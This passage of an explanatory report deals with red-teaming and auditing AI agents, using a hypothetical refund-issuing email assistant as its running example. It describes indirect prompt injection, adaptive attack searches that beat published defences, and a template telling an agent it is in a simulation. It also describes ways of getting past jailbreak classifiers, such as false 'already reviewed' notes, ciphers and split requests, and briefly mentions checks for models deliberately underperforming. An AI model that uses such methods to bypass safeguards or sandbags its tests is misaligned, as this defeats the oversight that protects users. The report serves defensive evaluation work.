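| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
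|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The bound is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as many tests. To be fairly confident of resisting someone who sends 50 emails, the company would need about 3,000 attempts without a successful attack, which is practical with automation but not by hand.

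These figures are valid only if the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success. The tester's emails must also resemble those that real attackers would send, the assistant must not change during the test, and the scoring must be correct.

Scoring is easy for refunds, because the refund tool records every payment. Judging whether a reply has disclosed something it should not is harder, and teams often leave this to another language model. Lempinen and colleagues used one that was right 92% of the time. If a judge misses a fifth of successful attacks, finding none in 60 attempts puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 6.1% instead of 4.9%.

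Independence is a harder condition to meet, because attempts vary in two ways. Emails differ in quality, and the same email can succeed one day and fail the next because the model chooses its words partly at random. Lempinen and colleagues therefore consider a single run insufficient. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, likewise warn that a success rate applies only to the session that produced it and may not be reproducible. But sending one email 60 times shows only how often that email works. Sending 60 rewordings of the same trick is not much better, because if the model recognises the trick, all 60 will probably fail.

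CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, measures the effect of repeating attacks. Agent hijacking is CAISI's name for indirect prompt injection that makes an AI agent carry out a harmful task. When CAISI attempted each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate across five such tasks rose from 57% to 80%.

The rise is smaller than the simple formula predicts. If every attack had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, practically all would have worked at least once in 25 attempts, but on average about a fifth never did. Some attacks probably worked nearly every time in a given situation, while others had almost no chance. It is therefore worth repeating a failed email a few times, but after that the tester will learn more by writing a different one.

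CAISI was also cautious about averages because the tasks differed so much. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Data theft succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage than the harmless email. Running a malicious script succeeded often and was also serious, because it could enable other attacks. For the assistant, testers should report forbidden refunds and leaked addresses separately. If they split 60 attempts evenly between the two and none succeeds, each has been tested only 30 times, and the upper bound on its success rate is about 9.5%.

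### Attackers who adapt

The upper bound applies only to attacks like those the tester sent. A real attacker who fails will use that failure to choose a different attack.

Testing an agent only with existing attacks can greatly understate how vulnerable it is. CAISI tested an agent in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces created by researchers at ETH Zurich, where agents encounter hostile instructions in their data while working on ordinary tasks. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to such attacks. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and measured them on other tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the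 time.

The team held back those tasks, so tailoring the attacks to the test cases cannot explain the improvement. The new attacks also worked in the three other simulated settings, which cover travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Running the old attack more times would have made the 11% estimate more precise without revealing the 81% rate. The model is now two years old, so neither figure should be applied to current products, but the same gap could occur wherever testers rely on attacks designed for an earlier system.

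In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts users write to make a model ignore its safety rules). For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

Their automated attacks run in rounds. In each round, a program proposes attacks, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best to propose the next batch. One version trains a language model to write better attacks, while another repeatedly changes the most promising texts. Later attempts therefore depend on earlier ones, so the formula for independent attempts no longer applies.

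One of the defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on that task. The standard attacks in AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this defence and a similar one, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful text presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the request did not help. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with the standard attacks to 96% with the adaptive search.

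More than 500 people took part in an online contest against the defences. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants between them broke the defences in every case. This compares the combined results of a crowd with those of one program, so it does not show that a typical tester would beat the software.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large amounts of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Against filters that flag suspicious text, the search program also had access to the filter's confidence score, whereas a fraudster who writes to the assistant sees only the reply and whether a refund arrives. Keeping a defence's design secret may not help much, though. Against a defence called MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without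 information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with full information.

Like CSET, they conclude that tests cannot prove that a system has no weaknesses. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how many attempts were made, who made them, and what the testers could learn from each failure.

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a competition, run with AI companies and government institutes, that tested newer models on a much larger scale. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 families. Each attacker controlled one piece of text that an agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once.

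The results complicate the argument about adaptation, because successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, as they would if the chance of success were constant. If attackers were steadily learning, the curves should have bent upwards. Several did bend upwards after a few thousand attempts, possibly when participants found a strategy that worked and began to reuse it. The steady overall rate is also an average over people of very different skill. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 attacks in that group came from one person, and a team without such a person could easily test a system and find no vulnerabilities.

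Attacks that defeated strong models usually worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The researchers publicly released 95 attacks that beat Qwen but failed on every closed model tested (one whose developer keeps its internals private). If the customer-service assistant used one of those closed models and none of the released attacks worked on it, that would be almost no evidence that it was secure.

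The competition's percentages do not transfer directly to a real product. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, which made their task easier than a stranger's. But they could not draw an agent into a longer exchange, as a fraudster could by replying to the assistant's emails. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real deployments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had repeated the competition several times by August 2026 and had also set up a bounty for attacks on agent software in commercial use. The bounty is closer to what a company like the one in the example needs to know.

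None of this affects the $200 limit, because the refund tool's code enforces it regardless of what an email contains. When the company can enforce a limit in ordinary software instead of relying on the model, one careful reading of the code can replace many test attacks.

### When a narrow result misleads

Even a deep test of the right attacks can lead to a wrong conclusion if it covers too little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls treating a part as if it were enough to judge the whole an "abstraction error". It argues that outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models should consider the company as a whole. It describes four forms of the error, all of which have equivalents in smaller businesses.

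The first is portfolio blindness, in which auditors examine the most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. A model developer may have internal versions with broader permissions than its public product. The company in the example might have its email assistant audited while its telephone staff use another version with a refund limit of $2,000.

Configuration drift occurs when the system in use no longer matches, or never matched, the one the auditors tested. The model may be the same, but somebody has changed its instructions, loosened a filter or connected a new tool. If, a week after the audit, a company lets its assistant change delivery addresses, fraudsters have a new way to profit that nobody has tested.

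*From Firewalls to Frontiers* warns of the third error, non-compositional safety, in which safe components form an unsafe whole. The assistant's document search and refund tool might each pass every test, yet together let a sentence in a document trigger a payment.

A boundary mismatch occurs when auditors examine a well-protected way into a system but not a weaker one that leads to something more valuable. The paper's example is a developer that protects its public service but poorly secures the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so a thief could run the model without the safeguards. For the assistant, the weaker way in might be the file that holds its instructions, if an outside contractor can edit it.

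A narrow finding can be sound if it states its limits. For example, auditors who report that they tested refunds by email in one release are making no claim about telephone staff or delivery addresses. This is standard security practice. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8 Mappings* describes penetration testing in terms of resistance to adversaries "within specified constraints", such as time, resources and skills. Brundage and colleagues accept that an individual audit may concentrate on one component, and that a favourable finding about one system is not false merely because another system is worse. But they object to treating such a finding as representative. They want findings to come with explicit assumptions and conditions, and to lapse when those no longer hold.

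The reply deals well with configuration drift, since readers can tell when a finding has expired if it names the release, the instructions and the connected tools. It deals less well with portfolio blindness, because even an accurate statement of limits does not explain why the company chose that system. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors easily drift, often unintentionally, towards whatever is easiest to examine. A company could also choose an easy system on purpose, and then advertise that its assistant had "passed a security audit". The report should therefore state who chose the scope and why, and list the closely related systems that nobody tested. That list would also expose many boundary mismatches.

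The reply fails when the testers do not know which limits matter. The targeted audit described earlier tests whether text in an incoming email can trigger a forbidden refund, and it leaves out the document search. Suppose employees save difficult customer emails in the internal documents as examples for their colleagues. An attacker's text could then enter through the inbox, stay in a document for a month, and reach the model when the assistant searches for advice on someone else's refund. The auditors would have wrongly reported that email could not trigger a forbidden refund.

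Narrow scopes are still defensible, and a company with a small budget has no alternative. But the boundary should follow the route that an attacker's text can take, even where it passes through components that seem to have little to do with the question. If the company cannot afford to test the document search, the auditors should reduce the claim to match:

> Over ten days, two testers wrote 300 emails to test release 4.2 with the document search switched off. None produced a refund that the rules forbid. The testers could see the assistant's instructions and logs, and they revised their emails after each failed attempt. We do not know whether text from an email can reach the refund decision through saved documents.

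## How long an assessment runs and how long its results last

The two testers in the last example spent ten days on release 4.2 of the assistant. The ten days limited how much work they could do. Their finding applies only until the company replaces that release, which could be in two years or the next morning. The company has to plan for how long the assessment runs and how long its results last.

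### The phases of an engagement

An engagement usually has five phases. The company and the testers agree the scope, then the testers learn how the system works, attack it, write a report, and retest it after the company has made repairs.

Suppose the testers have ten working days for everything except the retest. They might spend one day settling what counts as a forbidden refund, two days reading the assistant's instructions and code, five days sending attack emails and two days writing the report. If the company sets up the test copy two days late, the attacks get three days instead of five, because the report is still due on the tenth day and takes just as long to write. The testers lose the emails they would have written last, after learning from their failures, and such attacks are often the most successful.

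Testers with a short deadline are also tempted to skip learning how the system works, because they can send published attacks without understanding it. The retest is also easy to skip because it comes after the deadline. It should include variations on each successful attack, or a filter that blocks only one exact sentence will look like a fix.

Tight deadlines seem to be normal in conventional security testing. *Hackers or Hallucinators* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that, where testers bill by the hour, about 71% of penetration tests have to fit into a single week. It also cites a typical price of $2,500 to $50,000 for a comprehensive test.

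### Time rules for banks and for general-purpose AI

European financial regulators set a minimum length for the attack phase. The *TIBER-EU framework* (2025), published by the European Central Bank (ECB), describes how to test banks and other financial firms with realistic attacks on their live systems, without most of the staff knowing. It allots time as follows.

| Phase | Time |
|---|---|
| Preparation, including scoping and hiring testers | At most six months |
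| Research into likely attackers, and choice of scenarios | About 4–6 weeks |
| Test plan | About 2–3 weeks |
| Active testing | At least 12 weeks |
| Test reports, and exercises in which attackers and defenders go over the test together | At most 10 weeks |
| Summary and repair plan | At most 8 weeks after the authority has assessed the reports |

The project lasts about 65 weeks, including 12 weeks of attacks, if the attacks take the minimum time and the other phases take the maximum time in the table. Preparation and reporting have maximum lengths, but active testing has a minimum, so a bank that falls behind cannot catch up by cutting the attacks short.

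If the defenders catch the testers and there is no other way to continue, the testers can stop working in secret and finish the exercise with the defenders. That time counts towards the twelve-week minimum. The European Union's technical standards for these tests normally require an external team of at least three people, led by a manager with five years' experience.

Even twelve weeks may be too short to imitate an attacker who can prepare for months. The EU standards therefore provide for a "leg-up", which is help for testers who cannot continue along an attack path alone, including when they lack time. Under TIBER-EU, the testers' plan lists the leg-ups they may need, with deadlines, and the final report records any they received. The auditors of the assistant could do the same. If no email has got past the filter by the sixth day, the company could switch the filter off so the auditors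 can test whether the model would issue the refund. A success after that would reveal a weakness behind the filter, but it would not show that an outsider could reach it.

TIBER-EU is guidance. The ECB (2025) notes in its guide for large banks that the only legally binding rules are the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on computer risk in finance, and its technical standards, and that these take precedence over TIBER-EU.

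The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, according to a statement on a Future of Life Institute website by the people who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign must draw up a safety framework before they release a model and set out in it what will trigger an evaluation. The chapter concerns developers of models that pose systemic risks, so a company that only builds an email assistant on another company's model will probably have to set its own timetable.

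### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues link the length of an audit to how much confidence it can justify. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. At each higher level, the auditors spend longer, have more access and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Duration | Access to the company's systems | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
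|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outside access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and some private documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial inside access, sample logs, some training data and records of past incidents | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
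| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full inside access, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and inspections of buildings at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, do limited red-teaming, read what the company gives them and interview key staff. They can find capabilities that appear under standard tests, basic failures in the safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They cannot find capabilities that take great skill to draw out, systems the company has not disclosed, or differences between the documents and what employees do.

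AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and red-team more extensively. They also investigate whether a model is deliberately underperforming on tests and check that the model they audited is the one in use. This can expose careless safety work and cherry-picked results. But the auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss sophisticated fraud or a problem in a system they did not sample.

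At AAL-3, auditors automatically monitor the company's models and computing, study how the models work internally and review major decisions as the company makes them. They should detect most concealment, including a large secret training run, if the company keeps good enough records of its computing use. Someone could still fool them by compromising the monitoring equipment, colluding with other parties or tampering with hardware before it reaches the company.

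AAL-4 draws on methods used to verify arms-control treaties. To catch even small hidden training runs, several independent teams make unannounced inspections, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. An entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in a well-studied cryptographic algorithm could still defeat them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. They call their cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty. Their dates for the two upper levels depend on significant investment beginning soon.

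Much of this is irrelevant to a single product. The company with the email assistant has no training runs to hide and would be unwise to pay $300,000 for an audit of refunds capped at $200. But the distinction between what the auditors checked and what they took on trust still matters. In ten days, they will probably have to accept the company's word that the test copy matches the live assistant. In two months, they could compare the two, examine a sample of past refunds, and ask employees how often they override the written rules. Their report should list whatever they did not verify.

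Time alone does not raise the level of assurance. Auditors who spent those two months sending emails from outside would know more about the assistant's resistance to email attacks, but they would still depend on the company's account of everything else.

### What extra time buys

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. For two leading systems released six months apart, it reports how long the Institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Both jailbreaks produced answers to requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes and used a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than 7 hours and required the experts to develop a new attack.

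Both systems were vulnerable, but a one-hour test would have broken only the first. Testers should therefore record how long each success took, as well as whether they succeeded. The company has a more urgent problem if the assistant's auditors get their first forbidden refund after 20 minutes than if they get it on the ninth day.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the difference as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That description is generous, because the figure compares two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas. The Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It also found that some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that a model could be much easier to break on other subjects. Seven hours is therefore not a sound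 basis for deciding how long a test should last, especially for the assistant, where the main threat is a stranger's email rather than a user asking forbidden questions.

Testers can also use extra time to improve their tools before they start. The Institute spent two weeks improving an AI agent it uses to measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Using a separate set of practice tasks, the researchers changed the agent's instructions, command-line tool and design. The new agent outperformed the previous best agent built on the same model. The experiment measured a model's hacking skill rather than a product's security, but in either kind of assessment, testers who start immediately with unsuitable tools may underestimate what an attacker could do.

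Assessors may spend some of the time checking others' work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop such models, says that fully replicating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends matching the depth of an outside assessment to the risk, and reports that assessors more often repeat only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping outside assessments manageable, but this way of choosing is sensible for a small audit too. With one spare day, the assistant's auditors would learn more by repeating a refund attack that worked once in ten attempts than one that never came close to working.

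There is no general rule for when to stop looking. For security tools that usually finish quickly but occasionally run for a very long time, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, give the best time limit as *αv*/*c*, where *v* is the value of a finished run, *c* is the cost per hour, and *α* describes how quickly long runs become rare.

If running times follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities with a few extreme values, the chance that a tool still running after *t* hours will finish in the next hour is roughly *α*/*t*. This chance falls as time passes. Another hour is worth paying for as long as *v* times the chance is greater than *c*, which is true until *t* = *αv*/*c*. If a finished scan is worth $600, an hour costs $20 and *α* is 0.5, the tester should stop the tool if it is still running after 15 hours.

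A company can use this formula to limit its scanning costs, but not to decide when people have searched for long enough. The formula assumes that success becomes less likely the longer a search runs. In the prompt-injection competition described earlier, successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, which suggests that the attackers as a group were not running out of ideas. It is also impossible to know the value of an undiscovered weakness in advance.

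### Automated testers

AI agents can now carry out penetration tests, which makes each attempt much cheaper. Peng and colleagues compared 13 open-source penetration-testing agents and two general-purpose coding agents on the same hacking challenges. They recorded more than 1,500 runs for a little over $2,500, or about $1.70 a run. This figure is not directly comparable with the price of a manual penetration test, because each run attempted a single challenge and a penetration test examines a whole system. The experiment also had a large labour cost, as more than 15 researchers spent four months reviewing the logs.

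They needed that review because the agents' own reports were unreliable. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a secret piece of text that proves it has broken in. Eight of the 13 systems reported a false flag on at least one challenge, for example by mistaking a piece of encoded text for the real one. Replacing the underlying model with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate the problem. An agent that accepts a false flag may also stop before it finds the real weakness.

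The agents particularly struggled to combine weaknesses. On a challenge that required several in sequence, 83.3% of the runs stalled before completing the chain. On another, about 57% identified the right published vulnerability but failed to build a working attack. The main comparison used DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, and newer models may do better. The agents were also attacking conventional software and had no inside information. Still, the assistant's more worrying failures are chains of this sort. For example, an employee might save an email as a document that later triggers somebody else's refund.

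While building their automated testing product, Inspectra, Noumi and colleagues also found that one of its reports contradicted evidence the agent had recorded earlier and described files the agent had never opened. The agent had run out of context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. In their worked example, the window holds 200,000 tokens, the agent's standing instructions take up 12,000, and each phase of the test adds 28,000. The remaining 188,000 tokens hold fewer than seven phases, so the earliest evidence starts to disappear during the seventh, and the model cannot detect the loss.

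The proposed remedy is to give each phase to a separate, short-lived agent that saves its evidence elsewhere and passes on a summary of about 1,500 tokens. The main agent can then keep track of nearly 19 times as many phases. These figures are calculated from assumed sizes, not measured, and a summary can leave out details that later matter.

Automated testers can also distort a success rate by counting every result they could not score as a failure. Suppose an agent sends the assistant 100 emails asking for private information, and the scoring program finds 5 successes and 80 failures but cannot judge the other 15 replies. Counting those 15 as failures gives a success rate of 5%, but the rate would be 20% if they were all successes. Noumi and colleagues warn that the unscored replies tend to include the most evasive and most severe ones, so testers should list them separately and have a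 person read them.

An automated tester can find only the kinds of weakness it tests for. If it scans the refund tool's code and attacks the running software but never sends the model a hidden instruction, it will miss indirect prompt injection however long it runs. An agent that adapts to what it finds also behaves differently from run to run, which makes its results harder to reproduce.

To test the assistant, the company could have an agent send thousands of email variations overnight and check each claimed refund against the payment records, which do not depend on the agent's judgement. The human testers would then have more time to look for chains of weaknesses and read the ambiguous replies.

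### How long a result stays valid

How long a result lasts depends on when the tested system changes, not on how long the test ran. A two-day review of the refund tool's code may hold for years if nobody changes the code. If the supplier replaces the model, the results of twelve weeks of attacks on it can become out of date. TIBER tests are long, but the ECB still describes them as snapshots.

Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when their conditions no longer hold. They would have each certificate define which changes are large enough to require a new evaluation. A certificate could also drop to a lower grade instead of lapsing. They point to aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. However, AI systems change more often than aircraft operators do, and there is no consensus yet on how large a change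 must be to require a new evaluation.

For the customer-service assistant, the company could agree the following triggers with its auditors before the test begins.

| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the model with a newer version | Every attack whose outcome depends on how the model responds |
| Tool | The assistant can now cancel orders | Every route by which outside text could reach the new tool |
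| Permission | The refund limit rises from $200 to $500 | The code that enforces the limit, and attacks that were previously not worth a fraudster's time |
| Data source | The assistant begins to read email attachments | Instructions hidden in attachments |
| Filter or instructions | An employee loosens the filter after customers complain | Every attack that the old filter stopped |

None of these changes requires repeating the whole assessment. If the company adds the ability to cancel orders, the earlier review of the refund limit still holds as long as the refund tool hasn't changed. A new model affects far more of the earlier findings, because the assistant's resistance to hidden instructions depends largely on the model.

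Triggers work only if somebody notices the change. A supplier may update a model without telling its customers, or an employee may loosen a filter without realising that an audit depended on it. The company should therefore automatically compare the live configuration with the one the auditors tested. Attackers can also invent a new technique while the assistant stays the same, so the company should treat the publication of a relevant new attack as another trigger.

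Testing on fixed dates does not depend on anyone noticing that the system has changed. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), DORA requires significant financial institutions to undergo threat-led testing at least every three years. A supervisor can easily check whether a bank has met that deadline. But if the company replaced the assistant's model every six months, a test every three years would miss most versions.

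Continuous testing closes much of that gap. Every night, the company could replay the auditors' emails against a copy of the current assistant and raise an alarm if one that used to fail now succeeds. This would catch many accidental changes within a day. It would not show whether the assistant could resist a new attack, because the saved emails contain only old ones.

Brundage and colleagues propose combining the three methods according to how fast things change. They suggest a thorough review once or twice a year for slow-moving matters such as governance and incident handling, a further review after events such as a new release, and automated monitoring of the system's behaviour and settings. They also caution auditors against overreacting to every change.

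A small company could follow the same pattern with a nightly replay of saved emails, a day or two of testing after any change in the table, and a new attack by human testers once a year. It should keep to the yearly date even if the nightly replay has found nothing for months, because the longer it uses the same saved emails, the more likely someone has tuned the filter to block them.

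## What testers are given and what the system may touch

A tester who has only an email address can send the assistant a malicious message and see whether a refund arrives. If none does, she cannot tell whether the model ignored the message, a filter removed it or the refund tool rejected the request. The company could tell her by sharing its logs. It also has to decide what the assistant may touch during the test, because a successful message on a badly prepared copy could make the assistant send a real customer's address to a stranger.

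### Black-box, grey-box and white-box testing

The labels black-box, grey-box and white-box describe how much testers know about the inside of a system, from nothing to everything. For researchers who study models on their own, the inside usually means the model's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). Most of the inside of an integrated system is more ordinary material, such as source code, the instructions in the prompt, permissions, logs and tool definitions (the descriptions the model receives of what each tool does and what values it accepts).

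The company in the example controls all of these, but it probably rents the model from a supplier that keeps the weights private. Its testers can have white-box access to everything the company built but only black-box access to the model. Calling the whole test "white-box" would hide this difference, so the report should list what the testers received.

| What the testers receive | Question they can then investigate |
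|---|---|
| An email address | What can a stranger achieve, how long does it take, and does anyone at the company notice? |
| The assistant's instructions | Which refund rules depend on the model obeying a sentence? |
| Tool definitions | What could the model ask each tool to do if an email misled it? |
| Source code | Which limits hold whatever the model requests? |
| The list of permissions | What could the assistant's credentials do that its job does not require? |
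| Logs | Which part of the system stopped a failed attack? |
| A switch for the filters | Would the model resist an attack that got past them? |
| The model's weights and activations | Does the model contain hidden behaviour that ordinary inputs would not trigger? |

A tester with only the first item is doing black-box testing, and one with the whole list is doing white-box testing. Everything in between is grey-box testing, so that label is the least informative of the three. One grey-box tester might have the instructions and another the source code, and only the second could confirm that the $200 limit applies to each refund rather than each order.

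### Access to the most capable models

Developers of the most capable models face a harder version of this decision, because what they share may be worth stealing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common vocabulary for deciding what to give outside evaluators who want to know, for example, whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. It treats access to the model, information about it and the time allowed as three separate choices.

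Evaluators with black-box access to the model send it text and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). This access is broader than an ordinary user's and can include early versions of the model, a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to turn the safety filters on or off.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. For example, they might see log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. This can greatly reduce the testing needed. As calculated earlier, it takes 1,000 failed attempts to put an upper bound of 0.3% on an attack's success rate. An evaluator who could read the probability that the model would begin a refund request might get a good estimate from far fewer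 attempts.

White-box access gives evaluators full access to the model, including its activations and its gradients, which measure how a small change to each number in the model would change its output. Evaluators can use these to look for behaviour that did not appear in the outputs they sampled.

A developer can share information about its training data, how it deploys the model, its internal test results and its safety measures. Charnock and colleagues grade disclosure in each area as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For deployment, minimal disclosure covers the standing instructions and a list of the model's tools and permissions. Substantial disclosure adds the tools' private configurations, and comprehensive disclosure adds the design of the software that builds the prompts and runs the model in a loop.

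They combine the three choices into access levels, which describe what evaluators receive. These differ from the AI Assurance Levels discussed earlier, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
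| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to those three standards in that order, but acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways.

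The levels are less distinct than their labels suggest. Evaluators at AL1 supposedly have too little time to rerun tests or design their own, yet AL1 and AL2 have the same 20-day minimum. AL1 also includes details of the safety filters' design and performance, which count as substantial information under the paper's own grading. In practice, outside evaluators have often had less time than any of the three levels requires. They had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model, so the evidence for its benefits comes from models whose weights are public.

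Charnock and colleagues are more useful on how the choices affect one another. Extra documents help little if evaluators have no time to read them. Deeper access to the model can partly make up for a short deadline. But documentation cannot replace white-box access when evaluators are looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into a model and can trigger later.

For the assistant, the separate headings are worth borrowing but not the levels, because "black-box access to the model, full access to our own software, ten working days" describes an audit better than "AL1" or "grey-box".

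### The risks of giving access

If a company gives something to its testers, an attacker could steal it from them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines this problem for closed models. The paper is from RUSI, a British defence and security institute, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

Its central table, the Access–Risk Matrix, rates eight kinds of access against eight risks. A high rating means the access is a primary means of the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps but is not the main means, and a low rating means it contributes only slightly or indirectly.

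Every kind of access carries some risk. Even the ability to send a model questions is rated high-risk for bypassing its safeguards, and medium-risk for theft because somebody could train a copy on its answers. Permission to read the model's internals is rated high-risk for theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change them is rated high-risk in four of the eight categories: tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, using it to cause real harm, and keeping access after the authorised period ends.

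The row most relevant to the assistant covers tools, connections to other systems and the login tokens for them. It is rated high for lingering access, because a backdoor in a connected tool could let an attacker return, and medium for safety bypass, because outside content can carry an indirect prompt injection. The row has no rating for stolen credentials, although another table in the paper links that risk to the same kind of access. A company that uses the matrix should add that rating itself.

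Attackers have already stolen credentials from an evaluator. In March 2026, they took a key to some public models from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, and used up a substantial amount of credit. Two months later, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but treated both as near misses.

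Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative. Google, which develops closed models and decides who may test them, supported the project. The ratings cover how much each kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack through a tester is. They are therefore a reasonable basis for choosing protections but a poor one for refusing access.

The paper suggests protections such as credentials that expire automatically, multifactor login, records of each session, a duty to destroy data and a checklist for the end of the engagement. For the assistant's audit, the testers' accounts could expire the day after the retest, and the testers would delete their copies of the instructions and logs that same day.

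### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how they had given the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, access to their safeguards against misuse. The companies chose what to publish and had an interest in showing that their products had improved.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers AISI's work from May to August 2025 on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, as well as a separate CAISI security test of ChatGPT Agent. For the safeguards work, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so that testers could examine one part of the system at a time, and stopped its enforcement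 system from banning their accounts.

The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some on universal jailbreaks that got past the monitors and others on configuration problems in the finished product that let harmful content enter or leave without passing through moderation. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, correcting how it enforced its policies and further training its classifiers, the models that flag forbidden content.

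Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work with both institutes. The institutes tested successive versions of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for detecting jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers received versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it as each layer of defence was added. They also had the system's design, a list of known vulnerabilities, detailed content rules and the classifiers' scores.

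The testers found that false claims in the text, such as a note that a human had already reviewed it, could get past the early classifiers. Other attacks disguised harmful requests with ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised text. It restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

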